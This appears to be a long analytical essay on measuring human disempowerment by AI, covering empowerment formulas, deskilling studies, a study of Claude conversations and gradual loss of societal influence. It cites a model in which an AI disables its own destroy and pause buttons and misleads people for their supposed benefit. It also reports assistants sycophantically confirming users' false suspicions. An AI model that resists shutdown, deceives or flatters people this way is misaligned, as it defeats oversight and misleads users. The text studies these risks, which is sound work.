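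Keeping a measure out of training doesn't fully protect it if developers use it to choose between finished systems. Suppose a company builds ten assistants whose true effects on people's empowerment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, and the estimates have random errors of the same size. On average, the assistant with the highest reading will score 0.22 bits above the mean, but only 0.11 bits of that will be real. Choosing it is still better than picking at random. Measuring the chosen assistant again would remove the exaggeration if the errors were random. If the errors came from something the measure leaves out, such as whether the lander lands, measuring again would not correct them.

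Developers can also tune a system to the human judgement they later use to evaluate it. The coding researchers chose the assistant's stopping rule for the main study partly because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. In the simulations, text counted as predictable if the model gave it a probability above 80 per cent. In the human study the threshold was about 6 per cent, so the assistant learned to write much further ahead. This was a sensible way to build something people like, but it means that the strong preference in the main study is better evidence that people like the tuned assistant than that they prefer to be empowered.

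### Tests that would settle more

None of these experiments secretly reduces people's power, estimates their empowerment from records of what they do, and checks whether the estimate falls. The tile game comes closest, because the researchers secretly set the hit rate. The information between hits and wins, calculated from 50 rounds of play, correlated above 0.98 with the value the researchers had set. So an estimate from behaviour can follow a hidden change very closely, at least in a game with two possible results at each stage and rules the observer already knows. But the researchers were estimating the information behind flow, which can fall while the player's empowerment rises, as the table above shows.

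A similar experiment with the lander would be more informative. At a random moment, the copilot could start reversing one in ten of the pilot's sideways commands, and an analyst who had not been told when could try to work it out from the flight records. If every sideways command had worked until then, the analyst would need 29 more after the change for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one reversal. Real flights are less predictable, so the analyst would need more than that.

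The experiment would also need comparison groups. In one, the copilot would behave normally, but the researchers would reward pilots for always landing the same way, so that they used fewer of their options. This should lower their effective empowerment but not their empowerment. In another, the copilot would prevent landing but leave every other manoeuvre available. A measure that failed to detect this change would be unsafe to use without a record of people's goals.

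Asking pilots how much control they felt they had at each stage would show whether that feeling changes with the estimate. Du and colleagues calculated their estimate throughout training and asked about control afterwards, but they report only the average ratings for each copilot, so their results do not show whether pilots with higher estimates felt more in control.

All these studies were also short. The longest sessions in Crafter lasted 20 minutes, and the programmers had 15 minutes with each assistant. Somebody who works with an AI for a year might get used to having less control and still rate their control as highly as on the first day. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, periodically testing what they could still do and asking how they felt.

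## Delegation, persuasion and lost skills

Over a year of working with an AI, people may hand it whole tasks, follow its advice and stop practising what it does for them. They still have every option they had before, including doing the work themselves or ignoring the advice, but they may have less control over what happens. Channel capacity, effective empowerment and goal-attainment power often give conflicting results in such cases.

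### Power that depends on an AI

Suppose Ana needs a program for her office and can write any one of eight kinds herself in a day. An AI can write any one of 64 kinds, including those eight, from a one-line request. Assume that every attempt succeeds, that only finished programs count as outcomes, and that each of her possible goals is to have a particular one of the 64 by evening. Her empowerment and goal-attainment power are then both 3 bits (log₂ 8) without the AI and 6 bits (log₂ 64) with it. Her effective empowerment also reaches 6 bits if she asks for all 64 equally often.

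Transfer empowerment from Ana to the AI also rises, from zero to at least 6 bits, because the AI can tell 64 requests apart. But it would rise just as much if the AI read her requests and ignored them, so it is a poor sign of obedience in a chat assistant.

The extra 3 bits can reasonably be counted as real power, because which program exists that evening depends on what Ana typed. Similarly, people consider a manager to have power even when her staff do the typing.

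The counterargument is that she has only borrowed this power. The company that runs the AI can withdraw it, restrict it or raise the price, and the AI itself might stop obeying. Any of these would put her back at 3 bits. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the company withdraws the AI before her program is finished, her capability for the 56 programs she can't write herself is 0.9. With ζ at 2, her goal-attainment power is log₂(8 + 56 × 0.81), or 5.74 bits. Even a 50 per cent chance leaves her with 4.46 bits.

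An observer can therefore learn little from a single figure about how much Ana depends on the AI, and should report her power both with and without it. If the gap between the two figures grows from 3 bits to 4, the AI may have improved or Ana may have become worse at working alone. Her power without the AI helps to show which happened.

Dependence can also affect how an AI behaves if developers train it to raise people's power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person has more power while the AI is running, and the AI controls whether its own pause and destroy buttons work. Under most settings, the AI disables the destroy button because its destruction would permanently reduce the person's power. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press one of the buttons or would lose too much power without the AI. So the more Ana relied on such an AI, the more reason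 it would have to disable its pause button.

Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing dependence by making the AI assume a small risk that it will start acting at random, or even minimizing people's power. Suppose Ana could learn to write a ninth kind of program. With a reliable AI, her power would stay at 6 bits, so an AI certain of its own reliability would gain nothing by teaching her. An AI that allowed for its own failure would also consider her power without its help, which the ninth program would raise by 0.17 bits.

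*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, discounts unreliable help in another way. It models people as expecting the worst action that the AI's commitments do not rule out. Such people would hesitate to rely on an AI that had made no commitments, so its help would add less to their measured power.

### Why the amount of AI use is a poor guide

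The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* criticizes proposals to track disempowerment by how much people use AI. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might not lose anything important, and many would see it as a benefit. The post recommends adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular way.

It contrasts an artist who can realize a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator, which it describes as closer to curating. The same contrast applies to Ana's programs. Suppose each program has ten details, such as the layout of a screen, and each detail has two possible settings. When she writes a program herself, she decides all ten. When she uses the AI, she names only the kind of program, and the AI always fills in the details the same way. Suppose too that she chooses each available kind of program equally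 often and, when she writes the program herself, each setting equally often.

| Measure | Writing it herself (bits) | Using the AI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 13 | 16 |
| Effective empowerment | 13 | 6 |
| Goal-attainment power, if she would spell out any details she cared about | 13 | 16 |
| Goal-attainment power, if she would only ever name the kind | 13 | 6 |

Her empowerment rises because she could specify every detail in her request, but her effective empowerment falls because she doesn't. Her goal-attainment power can rise or fall, depending on what she would do if the details mattered to her. She uses the AI in the same way whether she leaves the details to it because she has better things to do or because she no longer realizes that there are details to decide, but she has lost little in the first case and a good deal in the second.

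One reply to the post compares AI with musical instruments. A piano lets people compose music they could hardly produce with their voices. Software that edits sound waves directly can produce any sound, but it doesn't empower musicians in the same way. The editor would score higher on channel capacity because it offers more possible results, but the piano could score higher on goal-attainment power because a musician who wants a particular tune is more likely to get it. The post makes a similar point about a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons, which would have an enormous channel capacity but be almost useless to its owner.

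The post proposes three other signs of disempowerment: people can no longer predict what a system will do, they report feeling disempowered, or they approve an AI's decisions without really checking them. Researchers could test for this rubber-stamping by planting decisions that a human overseer should reject. If she approved 30 planted errors in a row, they could be 95 per cent confident that she catches fewer than one in ten. Her empowerment over each decision would still be 1 bit, because she could always have clicked "reject", even though in practice she would stop almost no bad decisions.

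Another reply supports the test but warns that it will mostly catch the failures its designers expect. The test may also miss the effects of an overseer's workplace. An overseer who spots every planted error might still stay silent about a real one for fear of legal liability, or her organization might take too long to act on her warning.

Some disagreements would remain even with perfect tests. One, raised in a third reply, is whether the people in Iain Banks's Culture novels are empowered, pets, or both. They have no real power over their society's AIs, called Minds. With the Minds' help, they would presumably each score very high on all three measures. Whether that is good enough depends on how much it matters that the Minds decide whether to help.

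### Steering a choice without removing an option

An AI can also influence people through advice. Suppose Ana orders equally often from four suppliers, each with a different product, so that her empowerment and effective empowerment are both 2 bits. An AI starts recommending the same supplier every time. She follows the advice for 85 per cent of her orders and divides the rest equally among the other three. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, but her effective empowerment falls to 0.85 bits because her orders have become more predictable.

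If the AI instead recommended a supplier at random each day and she followed the advice just as often, she would again use all four equally. Her effective empowerment would return to 2 bits, even though the AI would still be deciding most of her orders.

An observer could detect this by measuring transfer empowerment in the opposite direction, from the AI's recommendations to Ana's choices. If she is equally likely to follow the advice whichever supplier it recommends, this transfer empowerment is 1.15 bits. But it would be the same if the AI knew the market well and Ana was grateful for its help, so it measures how strongly the advice influences her but not whether the influence is harmful.

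Goal-attainment power can detect some kinds of persuasion, depending on what the AI changes. If the AI convinces Ana that two of the suppliers sell each other's products, she will order from the wrong one when she wants either product. She can then attain only two of her four goals, so her power falls from 2 bits to 1, provided the observer's model of her behaviour includes the false belief. If the AI instead convinces her that only one product is worth having, her power stays at 2 bits, because the measure does not depend on which goals she actually has.

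False beliefs can even raise the measure. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI following their objective might mislead people about each other's behaviour when the truth would make those people's goals harder to attain. For example, two neighbours might each save water only if they think the other will. If an AI falsely told each that the other had already started, both could end up with more water and more measured power. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI for any difference between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the AI predicts.

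### Looking for disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* tries to measure what these formulas leave out. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. The paper counts a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Values here are lasting principles that guide people across many situations, not passing preferences.

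The definition concerns outcomes instead of capacities because people can lose an outcome they value while still being capable of achieving it. In one example, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a comment for a public consultation, and the comment misrepresents their position. They could still have written their own, so their capacity is intact, but the action taken in their name doesn't express what they value. The definition also suits the available data, because privacy rules restricted the researchers to single conversations, which show little about how much a person could do in life generally. The researchers argue that a prisoner and a millionaire can each be empowered or disempowered *within* their situation.

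A transcript rarely shows a person's authentic values, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. The researchers compare this to a doctor's potential to disempower a patient. The doctor controls which drugs the patient can get and shapes how the patient understands the illness, but whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on how the doctor behaves.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small language model removed those with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the potential was at least moderate, the larger model also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

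| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Although these percentages are small, the researchers calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. In the most common pattern, users looked for confirmation of something they already suspected, the AI agreed enthusiastically, and the users built on its answer. Some came to believe that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. In cases of distorted action, users typically sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

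The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development was the most common use, at around 40 per cent of the total, and among the least risky, which supports the forum post's claim that the amount of AI use is a poor guide to risk.

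The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential grew over that period, sharply around June 2025. It also grew within the riskiest subjects, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases to explain it fully. The people who rate conversations may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will complain about them, and troubling personal conversations will make up more of the rated conversations that remain.

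Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They also did this when they had apparently adopted a false belief, but not when there were signs that they had acted against their values. This is a problem for the suggestion that people's own reports can reveal disempowerment, because someone who has been misled, unlike someone who regrets a message, usually doesn't know that something went wrong.

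The study is valuable because it examines a very large number of real conversations, but its rates are rough. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation except the severe ones. The rates are also so low that even rare mistakes would matter. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent.

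The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, as the researchers say, because people may regret a decision without going back to tell the AI. The study also has no baseline, and some of the people who came to believe in a conspiracy might have done so without an AI, perhaps encouraged by friends or websites.

None of the three formal measures would reliably detect these cases. The people who sent the AI's messages had as much empowerment as before, since they could have written anything. An estimate of effective empowerment would count the messages as the senders' own actions and attribute the effects of the AI's words to the senders. People with false beliefs would score lower on goal-attainment power, but only if the observer already knew the beliefs were false.

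### Skills that people stop using

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the decay of a skill that someone once had, caused by long disuse while an AI does the work. It notes that each decision to delegate may be reasonable even though together they wear the skill away. *Who's in Charge?* does not normally count deskilling as disempowerment, and gives the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but has GPS. It counts a lost skill only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values.

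That is sensible as long as the GPS works. It matches measuring a person's power with the technology, and the loss appears only when power is measured without it. Suppose that after a year of using the AI, Ana succeeds at each of her eight kinds of program only 60 per cent of the time when she works alone. Her goal-attainment power with the AI is still 6 bits, but without it her power has fallen from 3 bits to log₂(8 × 0.36), or 1.53 bits.

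Ana's empowerment without the AI would still be 3 bits if the observer kept the eight programs on the list of things she can do, because the right keystrokes would still produce any of them. The observer could correct this by removing the programs she has forgotten how to write, but would first have to find out which ones those are. Effective empowerment has a similar weakness, because what she types still determines what the computer does, even if her program is full of mistakes. Both measures concern how her actions affect results, but she has lost some of her ability to turn her intentions into actions.

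In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how well people work alone immediately after using an AI. They gave randomly chosen participants an AI assistant that already had the answers, removed it without warning, and then set everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

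| Experiment | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first version probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but participants with the AI could reach that threshold by copying its answers, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second version, everyone took a short test before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

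These results can be roughly converted into bits. If every goal becomes harder to attain in the same proportion, goal-attainment power changes by ζ × log₂(new rate / old rate), however many goals there are. With ζ at 2, the gap in the second version converts to 0.23 bits and the gap in reading to 0.46 bits. Channel capacity would instead measure the number of answers that participants could type, which was the same in both groups.

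Part of the gap may reflect a difference in willingness rather than ability. In each experiment, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in problems solved. Someone who skips a fraction problem because it doesn't matter to them hasn't lost the power to solve it. A measure of goal-attainment power shouldn't count such cases as a loss, but records of skipped problems don't show whether people were unwilling or unable to solve them.

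The results also varied with how people used the AI. In the second version, 61 per cent of those with the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The groups had similar scores at the start, but participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the result. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it cost less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone.

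Liu and colleagues see their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but the experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so they do not show that anyone lost a skill permanently. The control group also had more practice solving problems unaided, so some of the gap may be learning that the AI group missed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this research and gives a similar caution. It also describes a high-school mathematics trial in which unrestricted AI help lowered students' later scores, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm.

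Missed learning is especially hard to detect by tracking people over time. A student's power without the AI might rise every year and still be much lower than it would have been with more practice. Because there may be no decline to observe, a comparison group is necessary.

The best-known evidence of longer-term skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors in the three months before and after their clinics introduced such a system. When they worked without the AI, the share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the main objections: the patients differed between the two periods, the study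 did not record how long doctors spent looking, and other measures of performance did not fall significantly.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate did not differ significantly from their first.

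This design measures the same people's performance with and without the AI, which is needed to detect dependence. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise in the odds of finding such a polyp, while the Polish study estimated a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, though it can't rule out a smaller one. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough for their own skill to fade.

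## Slow loss of influence across a society

The colonoscopy studies compared what doctors could do without AI, before and after they had used it. Kulveit and colleagues consider the same kind of replacement spreading through a whole society over decades, with nobody switching the AI off to check what people can still do. They call the possible result gradual disempowerment.

### Why institutions serve people

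Large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these institutions cannot run without people. The rulers of a state that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, have reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content, whatever they would prefer. The influence people get from being needed is easy to overlook because they have had it in every society so far.

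In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A shop sells coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, less money reaches workers, and producers have less reason to make what workers want. Firms that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to firms that don't. Expecting automation has some of the same effect, since employers and students are reluctant to invest in skills that AI may soon make worthless.

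Governments have depended on people for taxes, administration and security. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, whose governments get most of their income from oil or similar sources and can give less attention to citizens they hardly tax. A government that taxed the profits of AI instead of wages could be in the same position. Soldiers and police can also refuse an order, which limits what rulers try to do. Automated forces would remove that limit without any change in the law.

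Ideas and customs have so far needed human followers, so those that badly harmed a community tended to disappear along with it. AI systems can write, recommend and pass on material, so an ideology that spread mainly among them could outlast its human followers. *Who's in Charge?* describes how human values could also lose influence while people are still working. If teams of people and AI work more efficiently than people alone, they will win the business even if their work fits human values less well.

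The economy, culture and the state may not keep each other in check. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, and fixing a problem in one of the three areas can create a problem in another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people lose the leverage they had over it as taxpayers, and the state gains leverage over them.

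This argument is based on incentives, and the historical evidence for it is limited. Rentier states are the closest thing to a test, and they don't all fit the pattern. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that developed while rulers needed people can outlast some of that need. However, Norway still needs people to run its hospitals, army and oil industry, so it is a poor guide to a state that could do without them altogether.

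### Objections

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that this kind of catastrophe is about a tenth as likely as one caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. The first of its two main objections is that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so handing decisions to an AI that shares our aims could be a very good outcome, and might even increase our effective control. The second is that society may be able to deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, whereas an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup may not be apparent until it is too late.

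The first objection depends on whose aims the AI shares. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system does exactly what its operators ask, because the operators are firms and governments under competitive pressure. It also matters whether people can take the decisions back. People keep the power they exercise through an AI, like Ana's power to order programs she couldn't write, only while the AI or its owner cooperates.

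A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility would solve the problem. The commenter uses the word in a particular sense, but it usually means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility in this usual sense would help only those with authority over the AI. A company's AI could accept every correction from the company while workers and customers lost their influence over both the company and its AI.

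The second objection, that society can respond in time, is harder to dismiss because a slow process leaves more time to act than a sudden one. But somebody has to notice the loss while people can still reverse it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the changes that cause the loss to also make it harder for people to coordinate. A timely response therefore depends largely on whether any measurement would show the loss early enough.

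### A million small losses

Suppose 1,000,001 people vote for one of two candidates, and each is equally likely to choose either. One voter decides the result only if the other million split evenly, which happens about once in 1,250 elections. Switching her vote to a candidate therefore raises that candidate's chance of winning only from 49.96 to 50.04 per cent. The channel capacity from her vote to the result is 0.46 millionths of a bit.

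Now suppose that an AI takes over the decision and the ballots no longer count. Each voter loses 0.46 millionths of a bit, which no observer could detect, and these losses add up to 0.46 bits. But the voters together could have elected either candidate, so as a single agent they had a *joint capacity* of 1 bit. They lose all of it, which is more than the sum of their individual losses.

An observer cannot correct the sum by multiplying it by a constant, because it varies with the number of voters and how divided they are. The sum is 1 bit for a single voter and 0.57 bits for three voters, and it approaches 0.46 bits as the electorate grows. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the first candidate, the probability that one vote decides the result is about one in 10⁹⁰. The sum is then practically zero even before the AI takes over, although the voters could still elect the other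 candidate if enough of them wanted to. Their joint *effective* empowerment is also practically zero, because the result is almost certain, so only the joint capacity falls when the AI takes over.

Small effects can add up for the AI as well. In the evenly split electorate, suppose an AI advises everybody and can raise each voter's probability of choosing the candidate it supports by a tenth of a percentage point. Its advice has an influence of about three millionths of a bit on any one person's vote, so a study of individual voters would find almost no influence. Yet the candidate it supports wins 97.7 per cent of the time, which means the advice has an influence of 0.84 bits on the result.

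The weakness of joint capacity is that it assumes perfect coordination, which a million strangers cannot achieve. Smaller groups can coordinate, which greatly increases their influence. If 1,000 of the voters always vote together and the rest vote at random, the group's candidate wins 84 per cent of the time. The group then has 0.37 bits, about 800 times the sum of what its members would have separately. An AI that weakened parties, unions or local newspapers could therefore greatly reduce what people can do together while leaving each person's vote as it was.

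### An aggregate that protects the weakest

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a different way. For a population at one moment, their aggregate is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and I is each person's goal-attainment power, which measures how well they could attain each of many possible goals. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how much the aggregate favours people with little power. The axioms allow any value above zero, so ξ = 1 is a legitimate choice. At that value, three pairs of people with 8 bits between them score very differently.

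| Power of the two people (bits) | Sum (bits) | Aggregate P (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 and 2 | 8 | 1.91 |
| 8 and 0 | 8 | −0.01 |

In the last case, making the first person all-powerful would raise the score only to 0. Heitzig and Potham also show how much weight the formula gives to a person's last bit. If everyone starts with 1 bit and one person loses theirs, no gain to one other person can make up for it when ξ is 1, and no gains to 1,023 others can when ξ is 10. They acknowledge that this may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights.

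This makes P well suited to detecting an AI that concentrates power among a few people, since P can fall even while average power rises sharply. Comparisons over decades need an adjustment for population growth, because each extra person adds a term to the sum and so lowers P. At 1 per cent growth a year, P would fall by 0.72 bits in fifty years even if nobody's power changed. Averaging the terms instead of adding them would prevent this.

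Inequality aversion does not make P account for joint power, because the first axiom for P is that it depends only on the power of individuals. If everyone loses the same amount of power and ξ is 1, P falls by just that amount, however many people there are.

The goal-based measure also gives strange results in the election. Suppose the two goals are to have one candidate or the other in office, and ζ, the parameter that rewards reliability, stays at 2. Each voter can attain either goal with a probability just above one half, so each voter's power is −0.998 bits. If the AI takes over and picks the winner by tossing a coin, this falls to −1 bit. If the AI always installs the same candidate, one goal becomes certain and the other impossible, and each voter's power rises to 0 bits.

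| Measure | Change if the AI tosses a coin (bits) | Change if the AI always installs the same candidate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One voter's empowerment | −0.00000046 | −0.00000046 |
| Sum of all voters' empowerment | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| One voter's goal-attainment power | −0.0023 | +0.998 |
| Sum of all voters' goal-attainment power | −2,300 | +998,000 |
| Aggregate P, with ξ at 1 | −0.0023 | +0.998 |
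| Voters' joint capacity | −1 | −1 |

The rise is smaller if the list includes a goal that voters have already attained, as the full definition requires, but it doesn't disappear. By this measure, an electorate would gain from swapping a close election for a predictable ruler. This happens because the measure gives higher scores to reliable outcomes, which makes sense when someone is choosing between suppliers but not when the uncertainty comes from other people having a say.

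One remedy, which Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote, is to base P on the collective power of every group, so that the electorate's loss of 1 bit would count. However, just thirty people can form over a billion groups, so in practice an observer would have to choose which groups to include, such as voters, union members or a company's shareholders, and estimate how well each could coordinate.

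### Winning an election without changing a policy

Anyone measuring joint capacity must still choose which outcome to measure it over. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI systems to explain existing law, advise on which new laws to pass and draft them. If both candidates would pass the same AI-drafted budget, voters have 1 bit of joint capacity over who wins but none over the budget, so an observer who recorded only election results would miss the problem.

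*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how people could lose influence over their government without anyone intending it. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more of it to AI. People then lose practice at deliberating, until they can no longer contest what the AI systems decide. This mechanism is hypothetical, but each step is familiar from smaller cases of delegation.

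Some important powers almost never affect outcomes in ordinary times. If soldiers always obey, their effective empowerment over whether an order is carried out is zero, and it stays zero after the government replaces them with machines. But their joint capacity falls from 1 bit to 0, because before they were replaced they could have refused. An observer would detect this loss only by including refusal among the soldiers' possible actions, even though nobody had seen them refuse.

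The consequences of losing such a check might appear only decades later. Heitzig and Potham's formula for long-term power can in principle account for them. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, a moment fifty years away has a thirteenth of the weight of the present. But each moment enters the sum as 2^(−ηP), where η (eta) sets how much the measure favours steady power over time. With η at 1, a fall of ten bits in P multiplies a moment's term by 1,024, which far outweighs the discount. The measure would therefore reflect a distant collapse if the model used to compute it predicted one. No existing model can reliably predict what laws, parties and technologies will exist in fifty years.

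### Prosperity that hides the loss

Growing wealth can raise people's measured power while their political influence disappears. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people direct falls from 100% to 20%. People then direct twice as much spending as before. If this doubles the number of goals that each person could attain with certainty, everyone's goal-attainment power rises by 1 bit. Losing the vote to the coin-tossing AI lowers each person's power by 0.0023 bits, so the gain is more than 400 times the loss.

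This happens because the goal-based measure adds up people's power across separate parts of their lives, so a gain in one part cancels a loss in another. The aggregate P gives extra weight to the people with the least power, but not to the parts of a person's life where they have the least. An observer would need to report political power separately and measure it for groups.

Culture can follow the same pattern. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous artists in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate work and share it more widely than before, while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. People could similarly have more films, music and conversation to choose from than ever but little influence on how culture develops.

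Economic power is in one respect easier to track than political power, because an observer can calculate people's share of spending. In the example above, that share would fall from 100 to 20 per cent while people's measured options grew. But a falling share does not always mean a loss of influence. If AI systems directed the other 80 per cent towards projects that people had chosen and could cancel, people would still control the whole economy.

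### Baselines that drift

An observer who compares each year only with the one before can miss a large loss. Suppose an AI administration reverses the electorate's decisions at random, and the chance of a reversal rises from zero by half a percentage point each year. The voters' joint capacity falls by 0.05 bits in the first year and by less in each later year. After twenty years the AI reverses one decision in ten, and the capacity has fallen from 1 bit to 0.53. An alarm triggered by a loss of 0.06 bits in a single year would never have gone off.

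*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns of a similar danger in armed forces, where small losses of control might escape notice until people have ceded their authority. The paper suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting or long-term studies might help. Such methods would detect the trend in the voting example if the observer kept the early data and continued to measure the same thing.

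Comparing every year with a fixed starting point would also detect a slow loss of influence. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could require an AI to keep long-term human power from falling below its initial level, but they warn that this may be impossible. A war or a drought could lower people's power whatever the AI did, and the fixed baseline would count that loss as part of the AI's effect, as with the flood in Ana's building.

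People's preferences may also change over the decades. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) deals with this by valuing all outcomes according to a person's original preferences. The loss is the value of what the person could have attained without the AI adviser minus the value of what they can now expect to attain. An adviser therefore cannot reduce the measured loss by persuading people to want less. The drawback is that the method also ignores changes of mind that people would endorse. Over fifty years, much of the population would be new, and judging their lives by their grandparents' preferences would need to be justified.

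### Losses that people cannot reverse

A slow decline is less dangerous if people can undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and lack any realistic means of restoring it. This distinction is useful because an observer then has to estimate both how much influence people have and whether they could get it back. The paper uses a score from 0 to 1 as shorthand for influence, but the score is uncalibrated and does not specify how influence is distributed among people.

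Empowerment may give no warning that the second kind of loss is near. Suppose a ministry employs 200 officials who could run it without AI, and needs at least 50 of them to do so. Ten retire each year, and nobody trains replacements. For fifteen years, ministers can still choose whether to run the ministry with or without AI, so they have 1 bit of empowerment over that choice. In the sixteenth year they have none. The measure falls only when it is too late, as with the game character whose options barely changed until it was close to death. Counting the remaining officials would have warned an observer years earlier, but only if the observer knew that the minimum was 50.

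Nobody knows where such limits lie for a whole society. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a small increase in AI capability has a large effect on human capability, scored from 0 to 1. With AI capability at 0.85, human capability declines gradually and settles near 0.55. At 0.90, it collapses to about 0.10. Over part of its range, the model also has two stable states, so at the same level of AI capability, a population that starts out capable remains so, while one that starts out dependent on AI never recovers.

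The paper partly calibrates the model using the decline in average mathematics scores in OECD countries between 2003 and 2022. Almost all of that decline came before the spread of AI chatbots, so the decline is weak evidence about dependence on AI. The model shows that a threshold is possible, but its numbers can't be used to estimate where one might be.

Ordinary economic figures may also look best shortly before they worsen. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone using wages to gauge workers' power would see improvement for most of the time available to act.

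### Indicators for a whole society

Since nobody can calculate the joint capacity of a society directly, Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that are easier to collect. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, their suggestions include the complexity of legislation, as a sign of how well people can understand it, and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces. They also propose tracking how much widely consumed content people create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems become.

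Each of these could give a false alarm or miss a real loss.

| Indicator | How it could worsen while people keep control | How it could stay steady while people lose control |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | AI makes most goods, but people decide what it makes | People earn most of the income by doing what AI managers tell them |
| Share of corporate decisions that AI makes | Directors set the aims and can reverse any decision | Directors sign whatever the AI recommends, and the firm records the decisions as theirs |
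| Complexity of legislation | Laws grow longer, but everyone has reliable help in understanding them | A short law gives an AI agency wide discretion |
| Share of popular content that people create | Readers commission AI-written books to their own taste | Human authors write to suit AI recommendation systems |

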